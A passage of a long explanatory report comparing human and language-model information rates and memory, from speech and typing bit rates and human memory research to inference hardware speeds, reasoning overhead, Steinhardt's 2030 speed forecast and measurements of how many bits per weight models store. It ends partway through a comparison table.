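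For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They counted syllables per second, leaving out pauses. They also used written texts to estimate how much information a syllable carries, given the syllable before it in the same word. This ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, and the two differences largely cancel. Multiplying syllables per second by bits per syllable gives an average of 39 bits a second. This rate varied by about 13% around the average, compared with 17% for speaking speed.

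A listener who follows the conversation can predict far more than a syllable pair allows. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how surprising each word of recorded English conversations was, given the words before it, and got 13 bits a second. They regard this as an upper bound, because people can also use gestures and their surroundings to guess what comes next. This figure and Coupé and colleagues' can both be right, because Coupé and colleagues measured the information in the sounds with almost no context, while Bergey and DeDeo counted only what a listener could not predict from the earlier words.

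*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the information rate of human behaviour in general, about 10 bits a second. Its main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 wpm, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters, or roughly 2<sup>10</sup>.

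Finger movement might limit the typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it immediately. Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. Competitors in memory contests study digits or playing cards and reproduce them later.

| Task | Information taken in | Time | Bits per second |
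|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits, enough to single out one arrangement | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of 52 cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

These are performances by champions, and ordinary people are slower. The online volunteers typed at 52 wpm, which is about 4 bits a second by the same calculation.

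The figure of ten bits a second is also only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits a second, for pressing the right button in reaction tests, to 30–50 for recognising objects. They give 28–45 for reading and, following Coupé and colleagues, 39 for speech. These rates differ partly because bits are counted in different ways. At one bit per letter, the convention used for typing, reading at 238 words per minute would come to about 20 bits a second. Bergey and DeDeo's method lowers the estimate for speech from 39 to 13.

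The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar summarise their view that this control occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The objection matters much less for comparisons with language models than with robots, because language models do the kind of work that the estimate describes.

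Other experiments cast doubt on a single fixed rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people tracking a changing visual target and separated the movements they could predict from those that corrected errors. The information in the corrections rose as the task became harder, so the rate partly reflects how much a task demands. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated that cognitive control, which people use to select what to attend to, handles only 3 to 4 bits a second.

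All these rates depend on what the experimenter counts as a different outcome. For typing, Zheng and Meister count which key the typist presses and treat the force of the keystroke as noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the quantity as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove per second. Zheng and Meister's comparison with a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second is misleading because the connection's figure includes every detail of the picture, while the human figure includes only the choices that matter to the task. A fair figure for a machine would also leave out details that don't matter to the task.

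### How much people can hold

Working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at one moment, is very small. Psychologists long put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and estimated the capacity at about four. The items are "chunks", meaning anything a person already knows as a unit. The letters F, B and I are three chunks to a child but one to an American adult. Chess masters can recall a whole board because they see familiar groups of pieces where a novice sees separate ones. How much information four chunks hold therefore depends on what the person has learned.

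The most influential estimate of human long-term memory is about a billion bits, from Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). Bostrom cited it in arguing that computers store more than people. Landauer gathered experiments in which people had read texts or looked at pictures and later answered questions about them. Many of the tests offered a choice of answers, so even a vague memory could raise the score. Landauer subtracted what people could have guessed without seeing the material, converted the rest into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was roughly one or two bits a second for quite different kinds of material.

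Seventy years contain about 1.5 billion waking seconds. At one or two bits a second, with an allowance for forgetting, a person learns about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in a lifetime. The estimate assumes that people learn all day at the rate they reach in an experiment, which is probably too generous. It may also miss a great deal, because tests of words and pictures don't measure physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

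Zheng and Meister calculated an upper limit in a similar way. Someone who took in 10 bits a second day and night for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits, less than 4 gigabytes. They added at most 0.8 gigabytes for everything the genome could specify about the brain.

Counting the brain's connections gives a figure half a million times Landauer's estimate. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and the strength of each can represent about 5 bits. The total is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or about 60 terabytes, which Zheng and Meister round down to 50. They consider this a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every possible combination of strengths would make a working brain. They suggest that the brain has so much spare capacity that it can store things very inefficiently. The two figures also measure different things, since the synapse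 count estimates how much the brain could hold and Landauer's figure estimates how much a person remembers.

Experiments with pictures seem at first to imply a larger memory store. In *Learning 10,000 pictures* (1973), Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 photographs for five seconds each over several days. When they later saw an old picture beside a new one, they picked the old one 83% of the time. Someone who remembered 66% of the pictures and guessed at the rest would get that score, so Standing inferred that the participants had retained about 6,600 pictures.

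In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) tested whether people remember more than the general subject of a picture. They showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then asked them to choose between an object they had seen and an alternative. People were right 92% of the time when the alternative was a completely different object, 88% when it was another object of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state, such as a cupboard with its door open instead of closed.

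Human memory for pictures is thus large and fairly detailed, but these tests measure only recognition. A person can choose between two pictures by remembering any feature that distinguishes them, without remembering enough to redraw either. Exact reproduction is much harder. The record-holder who recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes' study had to train for it, and those digits amount to less than 200 bytes. Competitors in memory contests typically imagine a walk through a familiar place and put the items along the route. Zheng and Meister remark that anyone with a true photographic memory would win all the medals in these contests, which nobody has done.

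### Forgetting and distortion

Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first careful measurements of forgetting in the 1880s, using himself as the only subject. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He used the time he saved in relearning to measure how much he had retained. After 20 minutes he saved 58% of the original time, after a day 34%, and after 31 days 21%. Most of the forgetting happened in the first hours, and it was slow after the first day.

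Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment. Dros spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after intervals from 20 minutes to 31 days. The curve closely resembled the original, though the results suggest a small jump upwards at 24 hours, possibly because of sleep. Each of these curves comes from one person learning meaningless material. People remember things they understand, use or revisit for much longer, so a lawyer would probably forget less than two thirds of a case overnight.

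What people do remember can also change without their noticing. In a classic experiment that Xie and Alanwar recount, people saw a drawing of two circles joined by a bar. Those told it was a pair of eyeglasses later drew something like eyeglasses, while those told it was a dumbbell drew a dumbbell. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32% of those who had heard "smashed" said they had seen some, against 14% of those who had heard "hit".

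People can make such errors even without a misleading question. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read out lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that left out an obvious associate, in this case "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second, and often said they remembered hearing it.

The size of these effects can depend heavily on the procedure. For example, describing a face in words makes people worse at picking it out of a line-up later. The original experiments found a drop of 22 to 25 percentage points in correct identifications. Xie and Alanwar report that the drop was only 4 points when 31 laboratories repeated the test with the description straight after the video. When 22 laboratories added a 20-minute delay before the description, as in the first of the original experiments,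 the drop was 16 points.

### What human memory does well

People quickly forget the wording of a text but remember its meaning. Jacqueline Sachs (1967), in *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, played recorded passages to listeners and then asked whether a test sentence matched one they had heard. After another 80 syllables, less than half a minute, listeners seldom noticed a change in wording but still noticed most changes in meaning. Remembering the meaning is often enough, since a juror, for example, needs to know what a witness claimed more often than the exact words. It may also explain some distortions in memory, because people who remember the meaning and reconstruct the details will sometimes get them wrong.

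People also learn from very little material. According to estimates that Xie and Alanwar collect, a 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms, or nearly six new words for each day since birth. By that age, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words of language, while a large language model is trained on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much text. The comparison leaves out everything the person has seen, heard and touched, so it doesn't show that the brain learns more from the same information.

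People can learn to recognize something new from a single example. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015), people saw one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. They were wrong less than 5% of the time. A program built for this kind of task did equally well, so the ability is not unique to people. But people can also do this with faces, tools, words and routes, and they keep learning while they work. A new employee who hears on Monday that a client dislikes phone calls can act on it on Tuesday without separate training.

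### Human figures for comparison

The conversions to tokens use the ratio of 1.33 tokens per word.

| Measure | Typical human figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, English non-fiction | 238 wpm (5.3 tokens/s) | Brysbaert |
| Silent reading, English fiction | 260 wpm (5.8 tokens/s) | Brysbaert |
| Reading aloud | 183 wpm (4.1 tokens/s) | Brysbaert |
| Highest confirmed reading speed, words flashed in one place | About 800 wpm (18 tokens/s) | SCOPE |
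| Typing, copying a sentence | 52 wpm (1.1 tokens/s); a few reach 120 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Typing, composing | About 19 wpm (0.4 tokens/s) | Karat and colleagues |
| Information rate of conscious behaviour | About 10 bits/s, with estimates from 3 to 50 | Zheng and Meister; Wu and colleagues |
| Working memory | About 4 chunks | Cowan |
| Long-term memory, from rates of learning | About 1 billion bits (125 megabytes) | Landauer |
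| Long-term memory, upper bound from synapses | About 50 terabytes | Zheng and Meister |
| Relearning effort saved after one day, meaningless syllables | 34% | Ebbinghaus |

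## How fast language models read and write

In early November 2026, most of the leading language models wrote 50 to 140 tokens a second, or about 2,250 to 6,300 words a minute (wpm). They read long documents several hundred times faster than that. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, reads about 760 times as fast as it writes. People read at 238 wpm and compose at about 19 wpm, so they read only about 12 times as fast as they write.

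### Why reading is quicker than writing

Language models read faster than they write because the hardware has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits only once for thousands of input tokens during prefill, but again for every output token during decode. On Epoch AI's rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, moving the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for an input of 8,000 tokens takes about as long, so a single request can keep both the memory and the arithmetic circuits busy. The arithmetic for one output token takes less than a thousandth of that time, so the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time while the model writes.

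### The memory ceiling

If the time to deliver the weights sets the pace, the fastest possible rate for a single response is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

where bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. The GB200 rack has a bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. Kimi K2.6's weights, at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes. Dividing one by the other gives a ceiling of about 1,150 tokens a second.

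Real hardware falls well short of this. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, and estimated that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth and that delays such as communication between chips added 5 milliseconds per token. Delivering the weights then takes 2.9 milliseconds, for a total of 7.9 milliseconds per token, or 127 tokens a second. The fastest GPU service for Kimi K2.6 reached about 146. Even with infinitely fast memory, the 5-millisecond delay would limit a response to 200 tokens a second, unless the model produced more than one token per pass.

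### Sharing the weights between requests

When requests share the weights, which engineers call batching, each delivery produces one token for every request in the batch. Epoch AI's idealised formulas, before the corrections for real hardware, give these results for inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000:

| Requests at once | Time to write all the answers | Tokens/s for each request | Tokens/s for the whole rack |
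|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.3 seconds | 767 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 333 | 667,000 |

Serving 100 requests at once instead of one reduces each user's speed by about 5% and multiplies the rack's output by 95. Above about 870 requests, the arithmetic circuits are fully busy, so further requests slow everyone down without increasing total output.

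Long inputs make batching less effective. Each time the hardware writes a token for a request, it has to fetch the intermediate results it saved for that request, and requests with different inputs can't share these results. The amount of arithmetic also grows with the length of the input. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches its limit at about 130 requests. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia racks of this generation sold by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for inputs of 128,000.

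Some advertised speeds are throughput and others are serial speed. NVIDIA's figure of up to 1.5 million tokens a second for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models is the total output of a GB200 rack, so it can't be compared with the 3,000 tokens a second that Cerebras advertised for one user of the larger model.

### Sparse models

A sparse model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of these groups for each token. Judging by its name, Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, a model that Artificial Analysis tracks, has 2.4 trillion weights in total and 95 billion active for any one token. At half a byte per weight, that is 1.2 terabytes in total but only 47.5 gigabytes per token. For a request running alone on the GB200 rack, sparsity would raise the memory ceiling from 480 tokens a second to about 12,000.

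Batching removes most of this gain, because different requests need different experts. If each token used a random 4% of the weights, ten requests would need about a third of them and 100 requests about 98%. This is why Epoch AI counts all 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, which is also sparse. Counting them all means that the first row of the table understates how fast the memory could serve a lone request. Sparsity still saves arithmetic in a large batch, so the same chips can serve more users.

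### More than one token per pass

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast "draft" model to predict the next several tokens. The main model then checks them all in a single pass, which it can do because checking existing text is like reading. If the draft model predicts five tokens and the main model accepts only the first three, the main model supplies the fourth itself, so loading its weights once produces four tokens. The main model accepts or generates every token in the output, so the quality doesn't suffer.

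Epoch AI estimates that drafting makes writing about three times faster for a given number of requests. Total output increases by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because drafting doesn't speed up prefill. The gain in total output also disappears once a batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, since checking wrong guesses uses arithmetic capacity.

Text-diffusion models go further by not generating text one token at a time. In a description quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model starts with a row of blanks, fills all of them with rough guesses and keeps perhaps a tenth. It then guesses the remaining blanks again, using the kept tokens as context. The text is complete after ten rounds, so a 1,000-token answer might take ten passes instead of 1,000. Each pass needs far more arithmetic because it covers the whole text, but ordinary decoding leaves arithmetic capacity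 unused.

Willison recorded Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. Google compared the model's quality to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models at the time. A year later, Gemini Diffusion's open successor, DiffusionGemma, returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds. Mercury 2.5, from a company that specialises in diffusion models, reached 1,178 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's tests but has no score on Artificial Analysis's overall measure of ability. Diffusion has so far made small models very fast, but there is little evidence that it works as well for the most capable ones.

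### Chips that hold the weights

Another way to raise the memory ceiling is to keep the weights on the chip itself. A GPU stores them in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras makes processors the size of a dinner plate, each cut from a whole silicon wafer. Each has 44 gigabytes of memory among its arithmetic circuits (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). The company claims its processor has 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia GB300 chip (Talpade, 2026, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*).

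A trillion-weight model doesn't fit on one wafer. Kimi K2.6, at 500 gigabytes, needs at least 12, and VentureBeat reported that Cerebras used about 20. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers, and a token passes through the wafers in order. While one user's token is on the fifth wafer, another user's can be on the fourth, so users share the machine without waiting for weights to be loaded for all of them at once.

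Memory bandwidth hardly limited the speed of the wafer system that ran Kimi K2.6. Each wafer has a bandwidth of about 21.6 petabytes a second, which would allow more than 40,000 tokens a second even if every token needed every weight, but Artificial Analysis measured 981. Passing data between 20 wafers, at 5 microseconds per transfer, accounts for less than a tenth of the millisecond that each token took. Much of the rest was probably spent running the model's many layers in sequence, since each layer must wait for the one before. Erdil derived a time of 20 milliseconds a token for GPUs from the same sequence of layers.

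Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, supports this explanation. Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens a second per user on GPT-OSS-120B, according to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. The chip appears to be the previous one running at twice the clock speed, with exactly twice the bandwidth per wafer, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Although the bandwidth doubled, the advertised speed on this model has risen by only about half, from 3,000 tokens a second in August 2025. Differences in software or test conditions could explain part of the shortfall. Cerebras also claims to be "up to 30 times" faster than GPUs, but it bases this on the same single model and doesn't name the GPU systems it used for comparison.

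Cerebras promises more than 1,000 tokens a second for models with more than 10 trillion weights. The company extrapolated this figure from its internal tests, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of a working service.

Wafers are expensive to use for reading, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory. In November 2026 Cerebras began running prefill (reading) on AMD's GPUs and keeping its wafers for decode (writing). Talpade reports that this gave five times as many tokens per megawatt on GPT-OSS-120B, at the same writing speed. The figure comes from the seller, but Epoch AI's calculations are consistent with a gain.

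Other companies have built machines on the same principle. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on its Groq 3 LPX system, with a 100,000-token input. On Artificial Analysis's general leaderboard, the same model runs at 35 tokens a second with reasoning and 61 without. Hardware can change the speed of one model by a factor of 50 or more.

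The start-up Taalas has gone furthest by building a chip for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Willison reported that the model writes 17,000 tokens a second on this chip, or about 765,000 wpm. The model was a year and a half old when the chip appeared in February 2026, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. A provider who wants a better model has to make new chips, which may take too long when models improve every few months.

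### Writing speeds in late 2026

The independent figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026. The labels in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is the writing speed divided by Brysbaert's average human reading speed of 238 wpm.

| Model and service | Tokens/s | Words/min | Times human reading speed | Source |
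|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 1,350 | 6 | Independent: Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 | 2,400 | 10 | Seller: implied by OpenAI's "up to 14×" |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 3,000 | 13 | Independent: Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 4,000 | 17 | Independent: Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 4,200 | 18 | Independent: Artificial Analysis |
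| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 235 | 10,600 | 44 | Independent: Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 33,800 | 142 | Seller: OpenAI |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,100 | 299 | Independent: Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-OSS-120B on a CS-4 | More than 4,400 | 198,000 | 832 | Seller: Cerebras, reported by StorageReview |

Comparing a model's writing speed with human reading speed shows whether a person could follow the text as it appears. The baseline for comparing writing speeds should be the 19 wpm at which people compose. By that measure, the standard version of Sol writes about 127 times as fast as a person, and the Ultrafast version nearly 1,800 times as fast.

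Most people do not use the services at the bottom of the table. OpenAI offered Ultrafast in August as a preview for a select group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. Celeris-1, like Mercury 2.5, has no overall score from Artificial Analysis, and GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025. The most capable models available on ordinary terms run at roughly 10 to 25 times human reading speed.

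### What hidden reasoning does to the rate

These speeds include reasoning tokens. If a model generates *r* tokens a second and produces *H* hidden tokens before an answer of *A* tokens, the average rate of finished text is

*r* × *A* ÷ (*A* + *H*)

leaving out the time for reading and queueing. Artificial Analysis measures the total wait until an answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, is complete. Its score for overall ability shows what the extra reasoning buys.

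| Model and reasoning setting | Ability score | Tokens/s | Wait for the whole answer | Finished words/min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 43 | 50 | 12.5 seconds | 1,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 52 | 51 | 18 seconds | 1,260 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | 67 | 5 minutes 56 seconds | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 58 | 91 | 23 seconds | 970 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | 89 | 2 minutes 38 seconds | 143 |
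| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | 94 | 10 minutes 33 seconds | 36 |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra delivers finished text at 63 wpm, slightly faster than an average person types when copying a sentence. If it generates a steady 67 tokens a second throughout, it writes about 23,000 hidden tokens to produce 500 visible ones. Opus 5.5 generates tokens faster but delivers finished text more slowly.

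The models are still faster than human writers. Someone composing at 19 wpm would need 20 minutes to write 375 words, so Astra is more than three times as fast and Opus nearly twice as fast. These leads are much smaller than the hundredfold lead that the raw rates suggest. The slowest settings are also optional, and they often add little for the extra time. Astra takes 20 times as long at max as at medium to gain five points, and Gemini takes seven times as long at its highest setting as at medium to gain two.

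Faster hardware helps most when the model reasons at length. At 750 tokens a second, a model would generate 23,000 hidden reasoning tokens in about half a minute instead of nearly six minutes. Readers would hardly notice the speedup in the visible answer, because it already arrives faster than they can read it.

Users still have to wait for newer models at their highest settings. In the 23 November 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 took 198 seconds to produce the first word of its answer and GPT-6.2 Astra took 153. Opus 5.5 took 337 seconds, down from 627 in an edition from earlier that month, and Gemini 4 Carbon's wait fell by more than half over the same period. The firm had probably changed its test questions, since several unrelated models sped up together. Waits from the two editions are therefore not directly comparable.

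### Reading speeds

Providers seldom publish reading speeds, but Epoch AI has estimated them by sending models inputs of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, mostly from old books, and timing the first word of the reply. It switched reasoning off and told the models to reply only "OK". It also put a new random number near the start of each input so that the models couldn't reuse saved results for the text after it. The measured times include network delays and queueing, so the estimates slightly understate how fast the models read.

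Epoch AI's fitted curves give the following times for 850,000 tokens, which a person would need about 45 hours to read:

| Model | Time to first word | Tokens/s | Million words/min | Times human reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.3 seconds | 31,000 | 1.4 | 5,900 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.1 seconds | 42,000 | 1.9 | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.1 seconds | 56,000 | 2.5 | 10,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.5 seconds | 74,000 | 3.3 | 14,000 |

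The rate depends on the length of the input. GPT-6.1 Sol takes 2.3 seconds to read 50,000 tokens, only 21,000 a second, because fixed delays make up more of the total time when the input is short. When the input is very long, each additional token takes longer to process. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra 10,000 tokens add 0.14 seconds to an input of 100,000 tokens but 0.32 seconds to an input of a million.

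The Claude models showed almost no such slowdown. Sonnet 5 took about 0.13 seconds for each extra 10,000 tokens at every length Epoch AI tested, though the results for Opus were too noisy to rule out some slowdown. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic has somehow reduced the number of comparisons between tokens. Several open models do this by using a running summary of the text in most of their layers, or by comparing each token with only some of the others.

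OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the model's context window as 1.05 million tokens. A person reading at 238 wpm would need about 55 hours to read that much text, or nearly seven eight-hour days. If Epoch AI's curve holds slightly beyond the range it tested, Sol needs about 24 seconds. A short time to first word shows only that the model has processed the text, not that it can find and use what it has read.

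Users have reasons to stay below the limit. OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, and its coding tool Codex by default condenses the history of its work before that history reaches the same length. The output limit is lower, at 128,000 tokens. At 54 tokens a second, Sol would take about 40 minutes to write that much, and at 750 it would take less than three minutes. A person would need almost seven hours to read it.

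### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a median forecast that language models in 2030 would work five times as fast as people, with a middle-50% range of 0.5 to 20 times. Steinhardt assumed that humans think at 380 words per minute (wpm), a figure that research on inner speech supports only weakly, which put the median forecast at 1,900 wpm. When Steinhardt's colleague Lev McKinney timed models counting upwards from one, GPT-4 wrote about 370 wpm and GPT-3.5 about 1,200. Steinhardt was unsure whether better hardware would outpace the growth of models, but expected little practical benefit from going far beyond five times human speed.

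By late 2026, standard services had passed the median forecast. Against the same baseline of 380 wpm, GPT-5.6 Sol's standard tier runs at 6 times human speed, GPT-6 Astra at 8, Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 11. All of these fall within Steinhardt's range, four years before the forecast date. These speeds include hidden reasoning tokens because the forecast was about how fast models think.

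Ultrafast runs at 89 times human speed, far above Steinhardt's range. But that range assumed that providers would run their chips for the greatest total output, and the forecast allowed separately for providers that would trade some output for speed. Under its rule, a provider can replace *k*<sup>3</sup> copies of a model with one copy that runs *k*<sup>2</sup> times as fast, which divides the total output by *k*. With *k* = 5, one copy that runs 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. If each of the original copies ran at five times human speed, the new copy would run at 125 times human speed and produce a fifth of their total output.

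The rule works by dividing each multiplication among more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to fetch. It fails when the chips spend too long exchanging results, the limit described in Erdil's economic model. Steinhardt thought speed-ups of at least 100 times were possible in theory, but also found that the possible speed-up had tended to shrink. Nvidia's H100 chip scored less than a tenth as high as its predecessor, the A100, on Steinhardt's measure of the maximum speed possible from dividing the work, because its arithmetic had improved much more than its memory.

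Prices give a rough check on the rule. In August 2025 Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, offered a version of Kimi K2 that ran four times as fast for an introductory price of twice the standard one, which matches the rule for *k* = 2. The full price was four times the standard one. In February 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast, where the rule implies about 1.6 times the cost. Buyers therefore pay much more for speed than the rule alone would suggest, but this can't show that the rule is wrong, because prices also reflect what customers will pay.

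The premium for speed may last. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. When chips are scarce, a provider gives up more income by reserving them for a few fast responses.

Steinhardt also forecast how much work the copies could do, based on the computing power used in training, as Karnofsky did. GPT-3's training used enough computing power to generate about 900 billion tokens, which is about 3,400 years of continuous human thought at 500 tokens (380 words) a minute. The computing power used in training grows faster than the power needed to run each model, so Steinhardt expected the figure to reach 1.8 million years by 2030, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. That would be enough for 1.8 million copies to each do a year's work in 2.4 months, if they ran at five times human speed.

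Existing hardware can produce that much text. Epoch AI's realistic estimate for Kimi K2.6 is 400,000 tokens a second per rack, about as much as 48,000 people would produce thinking at Steinhardt's rate. About 38 racks, or 2,700 chips, could therefore generate 1.8 million years' worth of tokens in a year. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long projects, the same output would take roughly 1,500 racks. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of this generation by the end of 2025.

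The future model Steinhardt described would be larger and more capable than Kimi K2.6, so it would need more hardware for each token. A model that produces a year's worth of tokens also does not always do a year's worth of work. Steinhardt called the future model a "sped-up worker" with unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses, rather than a sped-up human, and expected it to be limited by slow experiments and by the need for people to correct it every few days of human-equivalent work.

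## What language models store and recall

Fast reading is of little use unless the model can recall what it has read. How well it recalls information depends on whether that information is in its weights, its context window or an external store.

| | Weights | Context window | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| How information gets in | Training, over weeks or months | Prefill, within seconds | A model, program or person saves a file |
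| How much fits | Roughly 1 to 4 bits per weight in experiments | About a million tokens | As much as the disks hold |
| How exactly it comes back | Common facts reliably, rare ones often wrongly | Almost perfectly in the best models of late 2026 | Exactly, if a search finds it |
| How long it lasts | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Until the session ends | Until someone deletes it |

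### How much the weights hold

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge an encyclopedia contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up facts whose bits they could count. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program turned these into short biographies, with 50 possible sentences for each attribute. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and all the attributes together take about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

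Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models from scratch on these biographies alone. They used how accurately each model predicted the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about two bits per weight for models of many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights can store the facts about nearly four million of these people. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they had not just memorised sentences.

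The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store two bits per weight. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to one bit per weight. When each useful fact still appeared 100 times but seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two, because the models learned to favour the marked material.

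In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and each sequence 704. A model that has memorised a sequence assigns a high probability to each next token, so the sequence takes fewer bits to encode. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored.

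As the training sets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits of computer memory for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

These figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to another family of small models and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. Each experiment measures the most that a model stored under one training method, and a model trained with a better method might store more. All the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

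Real training sets contain far more text than models can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly two thousandths of a bit per training token. Such a model has to keep patterns that many passages share and discard most of the wording.

Morris and colleagues observed this change when they repeated their experiment with web text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text it had never seen. The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models continued it word for word. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. With the largest sets, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, the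 models completed training passages about as often as new ones. Texts that recur many times in training, such as famous speeches, are easier to reproduce.

### Comparing a trillion weights with a person

The table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's results to two sizes of model and sets them beside the human estimates.

| What is counted | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What a person remembers from a lifetime | 1 billion | Landauer's learning rates |
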